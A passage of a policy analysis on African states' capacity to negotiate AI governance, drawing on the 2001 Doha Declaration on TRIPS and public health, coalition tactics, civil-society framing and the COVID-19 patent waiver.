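African governments' experience at the WTO after 2001 suggests that adding staff does not by itself bring more influence. Nearly a third of the WTO's African members had no mission in Geneva when the Doha Declaration was adopted that year, and those that had one were sending only three or four people. Over the next nine years, most of the missing missions opened. The WTO secretariat's training and other assistance for African countries also grew, from 324 activities in 2000 to 1,513 in 2010. Yet Apecu judged African participation over the whole period to be "minimal, nominal and largely ineffectual".

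Lee is more positive than Apecu, and argues that African states became influential in the Doha Round because they learned to refuse bad offers. Apecu compares the number of African statements, proposals and chairmanships with Africa's share of the membership, which measures activity better than influence. Lee draws on 24 interviews, many with African officials who had reason to stress their own importance, and concedes that blocking a deal did not win African states the changes they wanted on agriculture.

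Apecu ranks a shortage of specialists below several other causes of weak participation. These include a habit of asking for exemptions instead of proposing rules, poor coordination with capitals, poor distribution of negotiators among subjects, and Africa's small share of world trade. Individuals could sometimes overcome a lack of staff. Lesotho's mission was small, but it provided chairs for the committees on safeguards and on technical barriers to trade. Apecu credits the delegates' commitment, though commitment is hard to measure separately from the success it is supposed to explain.

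Negotiating the Doha Declaration also took fewer staff than a full trade round. The declaration dealt with one subject in seven paragraphs, so the African Group needed only a few people who understood a handful of TRIPS articles, rather than delegates for 147 meetings a week. A decade earlier, India had also managed to work on a specific clause with a small team, when it took Watal off every subject except intellectual property.

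A country still needs at least one specialist, because without one it may not notice that a new subject concerns it until others have written the text. But staffing cannot explain why richer governments gave way in 2001. The coalition, the public campaign on AIDS and the rich countries' wish for a new trade round are more promising explanations.

### African capacity for AI talks

There is much less data on AI negotiators than on trade missions. The available studies count strategies, budgets and institutions, but these counts don't show how many officials could amend a draft on AI safety.

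*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 countries on 12 criteria, including funding, laws, monitoring and work with foreign partners. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, with 20 points out of 24, followed by Kenya and Mauritius with 19. More than half of the 20 countries had published or drafted a national strategy, but few had attached a budget or a system for checking progress. About 34 other African countries had no AI policy. The scores are the judgement of two authors at a private firm, so the details they collected are more useful than the ranking.

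AI budgets are a poor measure of negotiating strength. Ethiopia's Artificial Intelligence Institute, which reports to the prime minister, received 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) in July 2025, 42% more than the year before. It builds tools such as a system for detecting breast cancer. Kenya's plan is far larger, reportedly worth $1.1 billion by 2030, but most of that is for infrastructure. Mauritius is setting up an AI unit in its technology ministry and has set aside 25 million rupees (roughly $550,000) for AI in public services. A ministry unit is closer to what a delegation needs than a data centre is, even if it costs far less.

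Training has a similar bias. Egypt graduated 1,300 AI trainees in July 2025, and a Google-funded programme is training 3,000 young Kenyans. These programmes may produce future experts, but they do not teach diplomats to negotiate or regulators to inspect a model. Onunwa and Shehu report that 35 African countries have data protection laws but that few regulators have the technical skill to audit an algorithm. Kenya has the most direct route to that skill because it is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

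A delegation also needs instructions, and the most relevant evidence on these is a July 2026 study by Iluobe and Selvan in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of the African Union and 13 countries. They graded each country on its tone and on how much weight it gave to development and to safety, and they also graded the strategies on how specific their plans were.

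All 14 strategies strongly emphasize development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco were rated high and six countries low: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia. Leaders' speeches did not always match the strategies. Ethiopia's strategy was rated medium to high on safety, but its public statements were rated low.

Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and breaches of privacy, from "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or the loss of human control over advanced systems. They found that African governments wrote mostly about proximate risks and hardly at all about structural ones. This conclusion may be too strong, because by their own account Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms, which are both concerns about concentrated power. Their conclusion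 is better supported for risks from frontier models themselves, such as systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

The study measures what governments say they care about, and Iluobe and Selvan state that it does not measure governments' ability to act. Its sample is small, is weighted towards occasions where AI was the main subject, and leaves out some material because of language. Even so, a diplomat sent to frontier safety talks with only a national strategy for guidance would often find little in it to turn into an amendment.

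### A minimum team, alone and pooled

Suppose a ministry wants to follow five sets of talks: the UN's discussions of AI governance, two technical standards committees, the international AI summits and the African Union's own meetings. If together they meet on 110 days a year, and each day of meetings requires two more for reading drafts, consulting other ministries and reporting back, the work takes 330 days a year. One person works about 220 days a year, so the ministry could cover the talks with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

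In practice the ministry would need three officials, because few people have all the necessary skills and some meetings will clash. One would obtain instructions from other ministries, another would analyse technical and legal text, and a third would negotiate. If each post costs $100,000 a year, the team costs $300,000. That is about 4% of the Ethiopian institute's budget, but more than half of what Mauritius set aside for AI in public services. A country with no mission in Geneva would pay more if it opened one. UNCTAD's sources in 2006 estimated the running costs at $150,000 to $1 million a year, excluding the salaries of diplomats sent from home.

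Ten countries could save money by sharing an office for the last two jobs:

| Work | One ministry | Ten ministries separately | Ten ministries with a shared office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and coordination at home | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Technical and legal analysis | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Negotiation | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| **Total posts** | **3** | **30** | **16** |
| **Cost a year** | **$0.3 million** | **$3 million** | **$1.6 million** |

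The staffing and salary figures are invented, but the pattern would hold under many others. Sharing saves nearly half the cost and lets analysts specialise more. Three analysts could be an engineer who tests AI models, an expert on technical standards and a lawyer. If all 55 African Union members joined and the shared office doubled to 12 people, they would need 67 posts instead of 165.

The African Group at the WTO already pools work at lower cost through focal points. One country follows a committee for the whole group and reports back, so a mission with two people can learn what happened in meetings it missed. Van der Ven and Luke recommend going further by giving the African Union's office in Geneva enough experts to draft proposals for the group. This would build on some existing coordination. In December 2025 the African Union's mission and the African Group held a workshop to align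 their positions before a WTO ministerial conference in Cameroon, according to ECA's *African Group convenes in Chavannes-de-Bogis to advance a strong, development-centered agenda* (2025).

A shared office cannot replace a government's own delegate in every forum. In 2023 the African Union still lacked observer status at the WTO, so its experts could write a proposal but could not defend it in a meeting. Rules on who may speak differ among AI forums, so the ten governments would need to check them before deciding which posts to share.

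African governments that share experts should still keep a post in each capital. The members of the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI) shared an expert office, which gave them a single patent system at low cost. But they had too few people at home to question the text it produced in 1999.

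## Building a coalition and holding it together: Doha, 2001

Two diplomats from Zimbabwe's small mission in Geneva did much of the visible work behind the Doha Declaration. Ambassador Boniface Chidyausiku chaired the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the TRIPS agreement, and Tadeous Chifamba spoke for the African Group. In April 2001 the group asked for a meeting about drug patents, and by mid-November all WTO members had accepted a declaration on them.

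### April to June: a request and a joint paper

In the first week of April, the African Group asked the TRIPS Council to hold a special session on patents and cheap medicines before the WTO's August break. Capdevila (2001), in *Africa Presses WTO on Drug Patents*, reported Chifamba's reasons: lawsuits by drug companies and complaints by governments had shown that the law was unclear, and the WTO could not ignore a subject the public was already debating. The best-known lawsuit was the drug industry's case against South Africa, which the companies dropped that month. The United States had also opened a WTO case against Brazil in February over a law that allowed compulsory licences when a patent holder did not manufacture in Brazil.

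A special session committed nobody to changing TRIPS, and almost every member supported holding one. But the African Group also said the results should feed into preparations for the November ministerial conference, so agreeing to the session made it harder to keep the subject off the ministers' agenda.

The group then submitted a joint paper with 17 other countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Thailand, Jamaica and Peru, for the session on 20 June. The full text is in Third World Network's *TRIPS and public health* (2001). Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, also helped with preparation. In June, several delegations discussed a draft of *TRIPS, Drugs and Public Health* (2001), a paper by the network's legal adviser Cecilia Oh, at Indonesia's mission.

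The joint paper's sponsors said they remained committed to TRIPS. They argued that the agreement's negotiators had deliberately left "room to manoeuvre" and asked the council to confirm that governments could use it. Several of their legal arguments relied on clauses developing countries had won in 1990, namely the open grounds for compulsory licences in Article 31 and the objectives and principles in Articles 7 and 8. The sponsors pointed out that the United States had itself imposed compulsory licences on tens of thousands of patents in antitrust cases.

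The paper left out one subject that rich countries wanted to discuss, differential pricing, in which companies charge less in poor countries. Its sponsors feared that such schemes would become a reason to restrict parallel imports. They also reserved each government's right to take its own position later, which made the paper easy to sign but left governments free to leave the group before November.

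More than 40 delegations spoke at the session on 20 June. *Developing countries call for action on TRIPS at Doha WTO Ministerial Conference* (Oh, 2001) describes how the African Group went beyond the joint paper by asking for a separate ministerial declaration, more time before developing countries had to protect drug patents, and a moratorium on WTO disputes over health measures. Malaysia, speaking for Southeast Asian countries, supported the call for ministerial action.

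The rich countries were divided. Norway suggested that they bring no disputes until the law was clearer. The EU accepted that governments could grant compulsory licences for any reason if they followed the procedures, but it preferred a passage in the preamble of the conference's main declaration over a separate text. The United States said TRIPS already struck the right balance. It also argued that Article 6 did not authorise parallel imports, and that a government could not grant a licence merely because a company imported its drug instead of making it locally. Five days later it agreed to withdraw its case against Brazil, although that case concerned the same point about local manufacture.

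Chidyausiku consulted members the next day, and by the end of the week they had agreed to meet informally on 25 July and hold another full-day session on 19 September. A WTO chair cannot impose a result, but these dates gave the coalition a reason to keep working and made it harder for its opponents to let the subject drop.

### September and October: the rival drafts

On 19 September Chifamba presented a draft declaration on behalf of the African Group and 19 other countries. Bangladesh and Haiti, both least developed countries outside Africa, had joined since June. Counts of the sponsors at the time ranged from 46 to 52, apparently because observers disagreed about the size of the African Group. The sponsors circulated the draft as a "non-paper", an informal text whose wording they were willing to change.

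Raghavan (2001) printed the draft's 14 operative paragraphs in *Developing country proposals for Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS*. In the first, ministers would declare that nothing in the TRIPS agreement "shall prevent Members from taking measures to protect public ...". Other paragraphs confirmed the right to grant compulsory licences and allow parallel imports. The most ambitious paragraphs would have let a factory in one country make drugs for another country that had issued a licence, and barred governments from threatening sanctions over health measures.

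The United States, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and Canada circulated an alternative draft the same day. They emphasised that patents pay for research and sought to limit the flexibilities to crises and emergencies. In a third draft, the EU proposed solving the export problem through Article 30, the TRIPS clause on limited exceptions to patent rights.

Negotiators argued most about the coalition's first sentence. *TRIPS, Pharmaceutical Patents and Access to Essential Medicines* (’t Hoen, 2003) reports that some rich countries thought it would create a new rule that overrode the rest of the agreement. The concern was reasonable because Article 8 lets governments protect health only through measures consistent with TRIPS, and the coalition's sentence contained no such condition. Read literally, it might have allowed a government to refuse drug patents altogether on health grounds.

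Stuart Harbinson, who chaired the WTO's General Council, left ministers to choose between two versions of paragraph 4. His draft of 27 October, preserved in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tripstekst til ministererklæringen fra WTO-møtet i Doha* (2001), put both in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. Option 1 began with the coalition's sentence but added a renewed commitment to TRIPS. Option 2 affirmed that members could use the flexibilities to deal with "public health crises such as HIV/AIDS and other pandemics". It also stated that the declaration "does not add to or diminish" anyone's rights and obligations, which would have made the declaration less useful to a government defending its drug law in a WTO dispute.

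The paragraphs on compulsory licences, national emergencies and parallel imports had no brackets. Harbinson warned that none of the text was agreed, but the coalition had evidently made much of its case before ministers reached Doha.

### Attempts to split the coalition

Early in the talks, American and Swiss officials told African governments and least developed countries that a declaration would mainly benefit countries like Brazil and India. This was partly true, since Brazil and India had drug factories and most African countries did not. In October, the United States followed up with two offers at a meeting of selected members in Singapore, then circulated them to all members.

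The Americans' first offer let least developed countries wait until 2016 before protecting drug patents. That extension was twice as long as the five years the coalition's own draft had requested, but it covered only medicines. The offer was less generous than it looked, because Article 66.1 of TRIPS already requires the council to grant extensions when a least developed country makes a justified request.

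The second offer was for sub-Saharan countries outside that category, such as Kenya and South Africa. Other governments would bring no WTO disputes against their health measures for five years. In June, the African Group had asked for a broader moratorium that covered every member and health measures in general. The American version covered only measures that improved access to "patented" medicines for HIV/AIDS and other pandemics. *Update on Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health* (Oh, 2001) reports that delegates wondered whether it protected generic copies, and whether a government would first have to prove that its law had worked. The offer also did nothing about bilateral pressure. The United States had earlier withheld trade benefits from South Africa over its medicines law, without bringing a WTO case.

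Many negotiators described the offers as an attempt to "divide and conquer". The moratorium failed at Doha, but the extension to 2016 became part of the declaration. Giving Chad or Bangladesh more time did not hurt coalition members such as Brazil and India, but a moratorium for one region could have implied that the same measures were open to challenge everywhere else.

The coalition's draft also gave each group of members a reason to stay. It offered least developed countries more time, countries without factories a way to import, and Brazil and India a secure basis for compulsory licences. Some negotiators proposed having no declaration rather than a weak one. The coalition's fallback, if there was no agreement, was TRIPS as it stood, with its flexibilities and uncertainties. That was tolerable, so the coalition could refuse a bad text.

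Oh and 't Hoen both worked for organisations that campaigned for the declaration, so their accounts may overstate the coalition's unity. But the sponsorship record supports their accounts. The African Group sponsored the papers in June, September and October, and the number of other sponsors grew.

### What Brazil and India added

Brazil gave the coalition a working example. Its government had offered free AIDS treatment since the mid-1990s, made many of the drugs locally, and threatened compulsory licences to bargain down the price of others. 't Hoen reports that AIDS deaths fell by more than half between 1996 and 1999. This decline made it hard to argue that poorer countries could not use cheap drugs effectively. Paulo Teixeira, who directed the programme, attended the June session and explained to the press how the American reading of TRIPS would restrict the programme.

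India's contribution is harder to trace in the 2001 documents. India co-sponsored the main papers and had long experience with the clauses at issue. It also had a large generic drug industry, on which African importers would depend. So even if India stood to gain from the declaration, as the Americans argued, its gain was compatible with African interests.

### Three days in Doha

On 9 November, the day the conference opened, WTO director-general Mike Moore warned that the dispute over medicines could prevent the launch of a new trade round. According to a campaigners' statement published by Doctors Without Borders (2001), 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific states had endorsed the coalition's sentence by 11 November. Together with supporting countries in Asia and Latin America, they made up a majority of the WTO's members.

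Ministers therefore took option 1 as the basis for negotiation. The United States, Japan, Australia, Switzerland, Canada and South Korea still preferred option 2. The EU called itself an "honest broker", a position the campaigners condemned as a refusal to choose. Switzerland objected to the phrase "access to medicines for all", but found it awkward to argue that only some people should have access.

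Brazil and the United States did most of the bargaining over the final wording, although the African Group had put the subject on the agenda and led the coalition for seven months. The Mail & Guardian's *WTO ministers thrash out generic drug deal* (2001) reported a preliminary agreement on Tuesday, 13 November. Ministers adopted the declaration the next day, after what Lewis described on the news site SciDev.Net as an all-night session.

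| Subject | Coalition's wording | Wording of the United States and its allies | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of TRIPS on health policy | Nothing in it "shall prevent" measures to protect health | Members may use its flexibilities in health "crises" | It "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect health |
| Interpretation of TRIPS | It "shall be interpreted" to support health and "ensure" access to medicines | The declaration does not change rights or obligations | It "can and should be interpreted" to support health and "promote" access |
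| WTO disputes | "Utmost restraint" over health measures | Five-year moratorium for some sub-Saharan countries | No provision |
| Least developed countries | Five more years, especially for health products | No drug patents required until 2016 | No drug patents required until 2016 |

In treaties, "shall" normally creates an obligation. "Does not" describes what TRIPS already means, and "should not" expresses how members ought to apply it. The United States could therefore say that it had accepted no new exception. The coalition kept the reference to health in general, and the final text left out the sentence denying any effect on rights and obligations. A government whose drug law was challenged could cite the declaration as all members' agreed reading of TRIPS.

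't Hoen goes further, concluding that countries may override a patent whenever it stands in the way of protecting health. This is too strong, because the same paragraph of the declaration repeats members' commitment to TRIPS, and a compulsory licence must still meet the conditions in Article 31. Activists at the time were less satisfied, complaining in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health "the fight is not over"* that rich countries had "crippled the legally binding language" most members wanted.

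Both sides gave up a good deal. The coalition lost:

- the ban on using sanctions or incentives to discourage health measures, and the promise of restraint in disputes;
- immediate permission to export under another country's compulsory licence, which became an instruction to find a solution by the end of 2002;
- extra time for developing countries outside the least developed group;
- paragraphs on approving generic drugs and on governments' use of companies' confidential information;
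- regular monitoring of the effects of TRIPS on health.

The United States and its allies got neither the limitation to crises and pandemics nor the moratorium. Harbinson's outline of 21 October had included a paragraph on stopping discounted drugs from being diverted to other markets, but it was already gone from the draft of 27 October.

### Why the United States and its allies accepted

In *Reframing the issue*, Odell and Sell (2006) explain how a coalition "lacking obvious power" made large gains against drug companies and their governments, compared with the situation before the 2001 talks. They argue that the coalition succeeded mainly because it and its supporters persuaded people in rich countries to see drug patents as a matter of health, and because it stayed together when its opponents tried to divide it.

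Odell's *Introduction* to the book containing the chapter claims more generally that weaker states' choices during a negotiation affect the result even when power is very unequal. It also states that the book's case studies do not test hypotheses, because the contributors did not select the cases at random. The chapter therefore does not rule out other explanations of Doha that fit the same events.

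Public opinion on patents shifted too early to explain the American concession by itself. President Clinton had relaxed American policy on AIDS drugs in Africa by May 2000, yet American negotiators took a hard line in June 2001 and again in October. Public concern helped put the subject on the agenda and made the American position harder to defend, but the negotiators were willing to hold that position for several months anyway.

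The evidence that unity mattered is stronger. Abbott (2002) also concludes in *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* that developing countries avoided being outmanoeuvred because they formed a coalition and maintained it throughout. If African governments had accepted the October offers in return for option 2, Brazil and India would have had to block a declaration supported by the countries worst affected by AIDS. India had seen something similar in 1990, when American pressure broke up its Commonwealth alliance within weeks.

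Three other causes may have mattered as much:

In October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores caused alarm in the United States. The American and Canadian governments said they were willing to set aside Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin (Cipro) if they could not otherwise get enough of the drug. Both were also asking poorer countries to accept a narrow view of compulsory licences. The coalition's demands and the EU's position date from June, so the anthrax letters cannot explain them. The scare probably made it harder to deny that each government may decide what counts as an emergency. But the United States still supported option 2 in Doha several weeks later, so embarrassment over Cipro was not enough to settle paragraph 4.

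Launching a new trade round required consensus, which gave the coalition much of its bargaining power. The EU and Japan had been campaigning for a round since at least April, and in June the EU's ambassador announced that the United States agreed. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States had a further reason to want a successful conference. But the need for consensus does not explain why the coalition succeeded on medicines in particular. Third World Network recorded other proposals for the conference that would have banned patents on living organisms and let governments exclude medicines from patents altogether. Ministers accepted neither, although supporters of those proposals could also threaten to withhold consensus.

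The EU took a moderate position, which deprived the United States of its most powerful potential ally. With Article 31, too, a developing country had done best on a clause that divided rich countries. Still, the EU did not support option 1 at Doha, and delegates suspected that it was being accommodating mainly to save the new trade round. Its trade officials had begun to change their policy on medicines by February 2001, under pressure from campaigners and the European Parliament. The EU's divergence from the United States was therefore partly a result of the campaign that Odell and Sell describe.

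The wish for a new round of trade talks best explains why rich countries needed an agreement that week. Because the coalition stayed united, they could not get one by offering its poorest members small concessions. With only one case, nobody can establish whether the declaration would have failed without the anthrax letters. A coalition planning for another negotiation should still give the letters little weight, since it cannot bring about a similar event.

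### Nelson's comparison of African coalitions

The size of their losses does not explain why African states form coalitions on some economic issues and not on others. In 2003, four African countries made a proposal on cotton subsidies to protect interests worth an estimated $300 million a year. But African governments formed no coalition against new EU peanut safety rules that observers expected to cost them up to $670 million a year. In *Introduction* (2016), Nelson uses the contrast to ask what else makes joint action possible.

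In *African Coalitions and Global Economic Governance*, Nelson (2016) compares food safety, intellectual property and agricultural trade, drawing on legal texts, other documents and in-depth interviews. Nelson finds that coalitions have more difficulty when many institutions share a subject, and when those institutions have many formal links with one another, because governments then have to coordinate several delegations, often from different ministries. Coalitions do better when one institution stands above the others and everybody can concentrate their effort there.

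Nelson's chapter *Global IP Governance and African Coalitions* links African influence on the Doha Declaration to where rules were being made. For a short time, rule-making on patents and medicines was concentrated at the WTO, so African states could put their few specialists there. Afterwards it spread out again among the WTO, WIPO and other bodies, and African coalitions achieved less. Nelson also considers intellectual property especially easy for rich countries to manipulate by choosing the forum. A senior WTO official told Nelson that it was "a fact that the Africa Group made a difference" in 2001.

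The theory fits Doha and cotton well but fits the TRIPS negotiations poorly. GATT was also a single forum that worked by consensus, and African states had almost no influence there between 1986 and 1994. Concentrating talks in one place seems to help only if a coalition is present, has a text and can refuse the deal. Nelson's *Conclusion* (2016) does give weight to decision rules and to the rewards and threats that states can use outside an institution. Its stated aim is to show that the propositions are plausible, which three subjects can reasonably support.

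### Broad bloc or single-issue group

A large bloc is difficult to isolate when decisions require consensus. The 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific states had many unrelated interests, but their endorsement at Doha meant that a majority backed the coalition's sentence. A broad bloc also already has meetings and spokespeople, so it can act on short notice. But its members may agree only on general language, and opponents can look for where their interests differ, as the United States did in October.

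A group that forms around one issue can choose members who want the same thing, including rich countries. A commentary on Infojustice argues that such groups, drawn from several regions, achieve more than blocs that rely on numbers or blocking. Its main WTO example is a group of 109 developed and developing members that sponsored a package in 2008 on genetic resources and product names linked to places, such as champagne. But the group did not get its package into TRIPS, so having members from several regions does not guarantee success either. The 2001 coalition combined the two approaches, with an existing African bloc supplying most of the sponsors and other countries joining for medicines alone. African governments could try the same on AI, since they share interests with different countries on different rules.

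### One demand or several

A single demand is easier to explain and harder to trade away. Ministers who had never read Article 31 could understand the sentence about protecting health, and campaigners could check whether a government supported it. *The Promise of Doha*, by the South African legal organisation SECTION27, attributes the coalition's effectiveness against American pressure to its "single goal".

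However, a coalition with only one demand has nothing to give up and may offer little to some of its members. The September draft had 14 paragraphs, so its sponsors could compromise on monitoring or test data without changing the first paragraph. But a longer list also lets the other side pick the items that are easiest to concede and present them as a fair settlement. The United States did this by offering the extension and a narrow moratorium. A coalition can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which demand it will not trade for the others, and by treating any concession to a subgroup as an addition to the deal.

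### When to accept

The argument for accepting on 14 November was that the coalition would not have as much bargaining power again, because rich countries would need less from it once the new round had begun. The American veto in December 2002 of a deal on the postponed import problem supports this view.

Shadlen (2004) is less favourable, arguing in *Patents and pills, power and procedure* that developing countries reinforced the global patent system by seeking clearer rules to protect them from arbitrary pressure, because they could not change the substance of TRIPS. A South Centre policy brief (2021) finds that the declaration helped governments use the flexibilities. But a contribution published by the South Centre (2022) concludes that the declaration's promise "has failed to materialise", partly because rich countries have since demanded stricter patent rules in bilateral deals.

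The coalition was probably right to accept the declaration. Refusing it would not have prevented those deals, and would have left the patent rules in force and the coalition without an agreed interpretation to cite. Postponing the export clause was the weaker decision. The EU had proposed a solution in September, and the coalition might have used its last days of bargaining power to press for it.

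## Framing the demand and working with civil society

In April 2001, the same month the African Group asked for a WTO session on patents and medicines, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against the South African government. Patients, lawyers and aid organisations had made the case too embarrassing to continue. The same campaigners helped African delegates in Geneva, whose missions were too small to do this work alone, by supplying legal analysis and price data, attracting press attention and putting pressure on politicians in rich countries.

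The campaigners also presented the issue so that people judged it by different values or facts, which political scientists call framing. In the 1980s American companies had described the copying of their products as piracy, which made the dispute about theft. By 2001 newspapers were describing the companies' drug patents as keeping medicine from dying patients.

### The South African lawsuit

South Africa's parliament passed the Medicines and Related Substances Control Amendment Act in 1997 to make medicines cheaper, partly by authorising parallel imports. The United States applied trade pressure, and drug companies sued in 1998. They argued that the law breached TRIPS and the property protections in South Africa's constitution, and that it would weaken the incentive to develop new drugs. The government denied all of these claims.

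Heywood (2002), who worked for the AIDS Law Project in Johannesburg, suspected in *Drug access, patents and global health* that the companies wanted more than to stop one law. Heywood thought they also hoped to win rights that TRIPS did not give them, especially on parallel imports, and to warn other developing countries against similar laws. Companies cannot bring WTO disputes, so their choice of a national court is little evidence of a weak case, though Heywood took it as a possible sign of one.

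Forman (2008), in *“Rights” and wrongs*, found little about AIDS drugs or human rights in either side's early court papers. That changed in 2001, when the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), a South African group that campaigned for access to HIV treatment, joined the case on the government's side. Its affidavits relied on the constitutional right of access to health care, which South African courts can enforce. TAC also submitted research disputing the industry's figures for drug development costs, and statements from poor people who could not afford medicines.

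Meanwhile, the case became an international story. On the day the hearing began, campaigners demonstrated in 30 cities. The South African newspaper *Business Day* printed a petition from 250 organisations in 35 countries. The medical aid organisation Doctors Without Borders (MSF) collected 250,000 signatures on another petition and persuaded the European Union and the Dutch government to call for an end to the case. The German and French governments followed. The World Health Organization gave South Africa legal help, and Nelson Mandela publicly criticised the companies' prices.

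The companies withdrew their case in April. In Forman's view, they recognised that the damage to their reputation would hurt them more than the law could. Because they withdrew, no judge ruled on whether the law was compatible with TRIPS, so other governments could not cite the case as a precedent. This gave the African Group a good reason to seek an answer at the WTO.

TAC's alliance with the government was brief. Before the end of 2001, TAC was suing South Africa's health minister. According to Heywood, the minister's main defence was a lack of resources.

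### Why the argument about patients succeeded

The most persuasive facts concerned prices. *Making Markets for Merit Goods* (Kapstein and Busby, 2009) reports that when antiretroviral drugs, which control HIV, reached the market in the 1990s, a year's treatment cost upwards of $10,000. By the start of the next decade, almost 28 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had contracted HIV, and fewer than 1% of those with the virus were getting the drugs. The World Health Organization and UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, officially held that poor countries should spend their money on prevention instead.

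Then Cipla, an Indian generic manufacturer, offered a pill combining three antiretrovirals for $350 a year. A health ministry with $10 million could treat 1,000 people at the old price and about 28,500 at Cipla's. Heywood compared Cipla's pill with a similar one from Glaxo Wellcome that cost $2,409 a year. In South Africa, importing or distributing the cheaper pill would have broken patent law. Campaigners could therefore point to a rule that kept a sick person from getting a pill that already existed.

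The industry argued that high prices pay for research, and pointing to the price gap did not rebut this. Campaigners replied that companies earned very little in poor countries anyway. According to Forman, Africa and the Indian subcontinent together accounted for 2.3% of global sales of patented drugs in 2005, while North America, Europe and Japan bought more than 85% of the world's medicines. The campaigners' reply is strong as long as cheap copies are not resold in rich markets.

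Companies and officials had also claimed that African patients would not take complicated drugs correctly. Later experience suggested that these patients kept to their treatment better than North Americans did. *Moralized Discourses* (2002) credits activists with opening "a hole in the intellectual property discourse" and with making treatment, as well as prevention, a legitimate response to AIDS in Africa.

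It is harder to establish how much of the change came from framing. Forman applies a theory by political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in which activists promote a new norm until enough governments accept it that others quickly follow, and places this tipping point at the South African case. UN bodies then began to describe treatment as a human right, and its price in many low-income countries fell to between $148 and $549 a year.

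The order of events fits the theory, but Indian competition was also driving prices down. By Forman's figures, 28% of people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were receiving it six years later, and by then large new international funds were paying for much of that treatment. *Linking Ideas to Outcomes* (2008), a response to critics in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues more cautiously that framing is only one influence on political outcomes.

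### What each organisation contributed

The campaign was a loose alliance whose members had different strengths:

- **Treatment Action Campaign** supplied evidence from patients and organised protests in South Africa. It could speak about AIDS with an authority that foreign organisations lacked.
- **Doctors Without Borders** explained the law to journalists. Doctors Without Borders' *Access to Medicines and the Doha WTO* (2001) is the transcript of a press call three days before the Doha conference, in which Ellen 't Hoen said that TRIPS regulated Barbie dolls and medicines in much the same way. A reporter asked why poor countries still needed a declaration when the United States had already backed down over South Africa and Brazil. 't Hoen answered that public pressure would not always be there.
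- **Oxfam** addressed the public in rich countries. Oxfam's *Patent Injustice* (2001) accepted that patents encourage investment but argued that the WTO's rules favoured companies too heavily. Its "Health before wealth" petition singled out the United States.
- **Third World Network** kept track of the negotiations. A week after the September session it published a comparison of the three rival drafts, which Africa Action (2001), an American advocacy group, sent to its mailing list. The comparison warned that the EU sounded sympathetic but had used almost the same language as the Americans on compulsory licences and parallel imports.
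- **Consumer Project on Technology**, an American group, collected precedents. Its director, James Love, told reporters on the press call that the United States had issued 178 compulsory licences on software patents in September 2001 alone. Such examples made it difficult to present compulsory licences as a radical idea from poor countries.
- **Health GAP and ACT UP Philadelphia**, two American activist groups, criticised their own government's negotiators. AIDS activists had already embarrassed Vice President Al Gore over South Africa during the presidential campaign, and the United States then dropped its trade pressure.

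The organisations also shared their legal work with campaigners far from Geneva. At a workshop in August 2001, Lawyers Collective's *Access to Affordable Medicines' Campaign Workshop* (2001) gave participants briefings by several of these groups, along with papers from the World Health Organization and the WTO. The groups' work gave African missions with three or four diplomats free research, although the groups chose the subjects.

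### A challenge to the campaign's facts

In 2001 the researchers Amir Attaran and Lee Gillespie-White disputed the claim that patents kept AIDS drugs out of Africa. They checked 15 antiretroviral drugs in 53 African countries and found patents in only 172 (21.6%) of the 795 possible combinations of drug and country. They concluded that patents were not a major barrier in themselves. If they were right, lack of money and weak health services mattered more.

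Heywood replied with the study's own data. Patents covered 13 of the 15 drugs in South Africa, which had the most serious epidemic and enough clinics to treat hundreds of thousands of people. Across the continent, companies had most often patented the drugs that doctors prescribed first. Generic manufacturers also needed South African sales to reach a scale that kept their costs down.

Treatment Action Group's *Patent Politics* describes how Oxfam, TAC, Doctors Without Borders, Consumer Project on Technology and Health GAP responded jointly to the study. They agreed that Africa faced many other barriers and needed international aid, but argued that the study had "unwittingly" revealed how much of a barrier patents were.

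The campaigners had the stronger argument, because a count that weights every drug and country equally is a poor measure of how many patients a patent affects. But the study did show that removing patents would not be enough in the many countries where companies had never applied for them.

### The COVID-19 patent waiver

On 2 October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend parts of TRIPS during the COVID-19 pandemic. The waiver would have covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information such as trade secrets. As *Negotiation of new international health law on intellectual property* explains, it would have lifted governments' duties under the treaty, and each government could then have decided whether to change its own law. The waiver itself would not have cancelled any patents or required companies to share their manufacturing methods.

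More than 100 WTO members eventually supported the proposed waiver. The need was plain, since only 1% of the nine billion vaccine doses procured in the first year went to low-income countries. The talks took 20 months, although the WTO's founding agreement allows only 90 days to consider a waiver.

Fischer, Vitale and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property and the Politics of Public Good during COVID-19*, wanted to know why. They collected WTO minutes and working papers, along with public statements by governments, drug companies, campaigners and international organisations. They worked inductively, which means that they drew their categories from the documents instead of deciding on them beforehand. They then sorted the documents by position, type of speaker and date to trace how the arguments changed. They identified three phases:

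1. **October 2020 to early 2021.** Supporters presented the waiver as a simple emergency measure in everyone's interest. Most opponents endorsed fair access but said the subject was technically complex. In late November, Australia, Canada, Chile and Mexico submitted eight detailed questions, about a month before the 90 days ran out. The sponsors' replies came to 42 pages.
2. **Early 2021 onwards.** Supporters called the waiver a moral necessity and accused opponents of protecting drug companies. The industry called it radical and a danger to innovation. Under pressure from Senate Democrats, the Biden administration announced its support on 5 May, but only for vaccines. The EU responded in June with a text that mostly restated what TRIPS already allowed.
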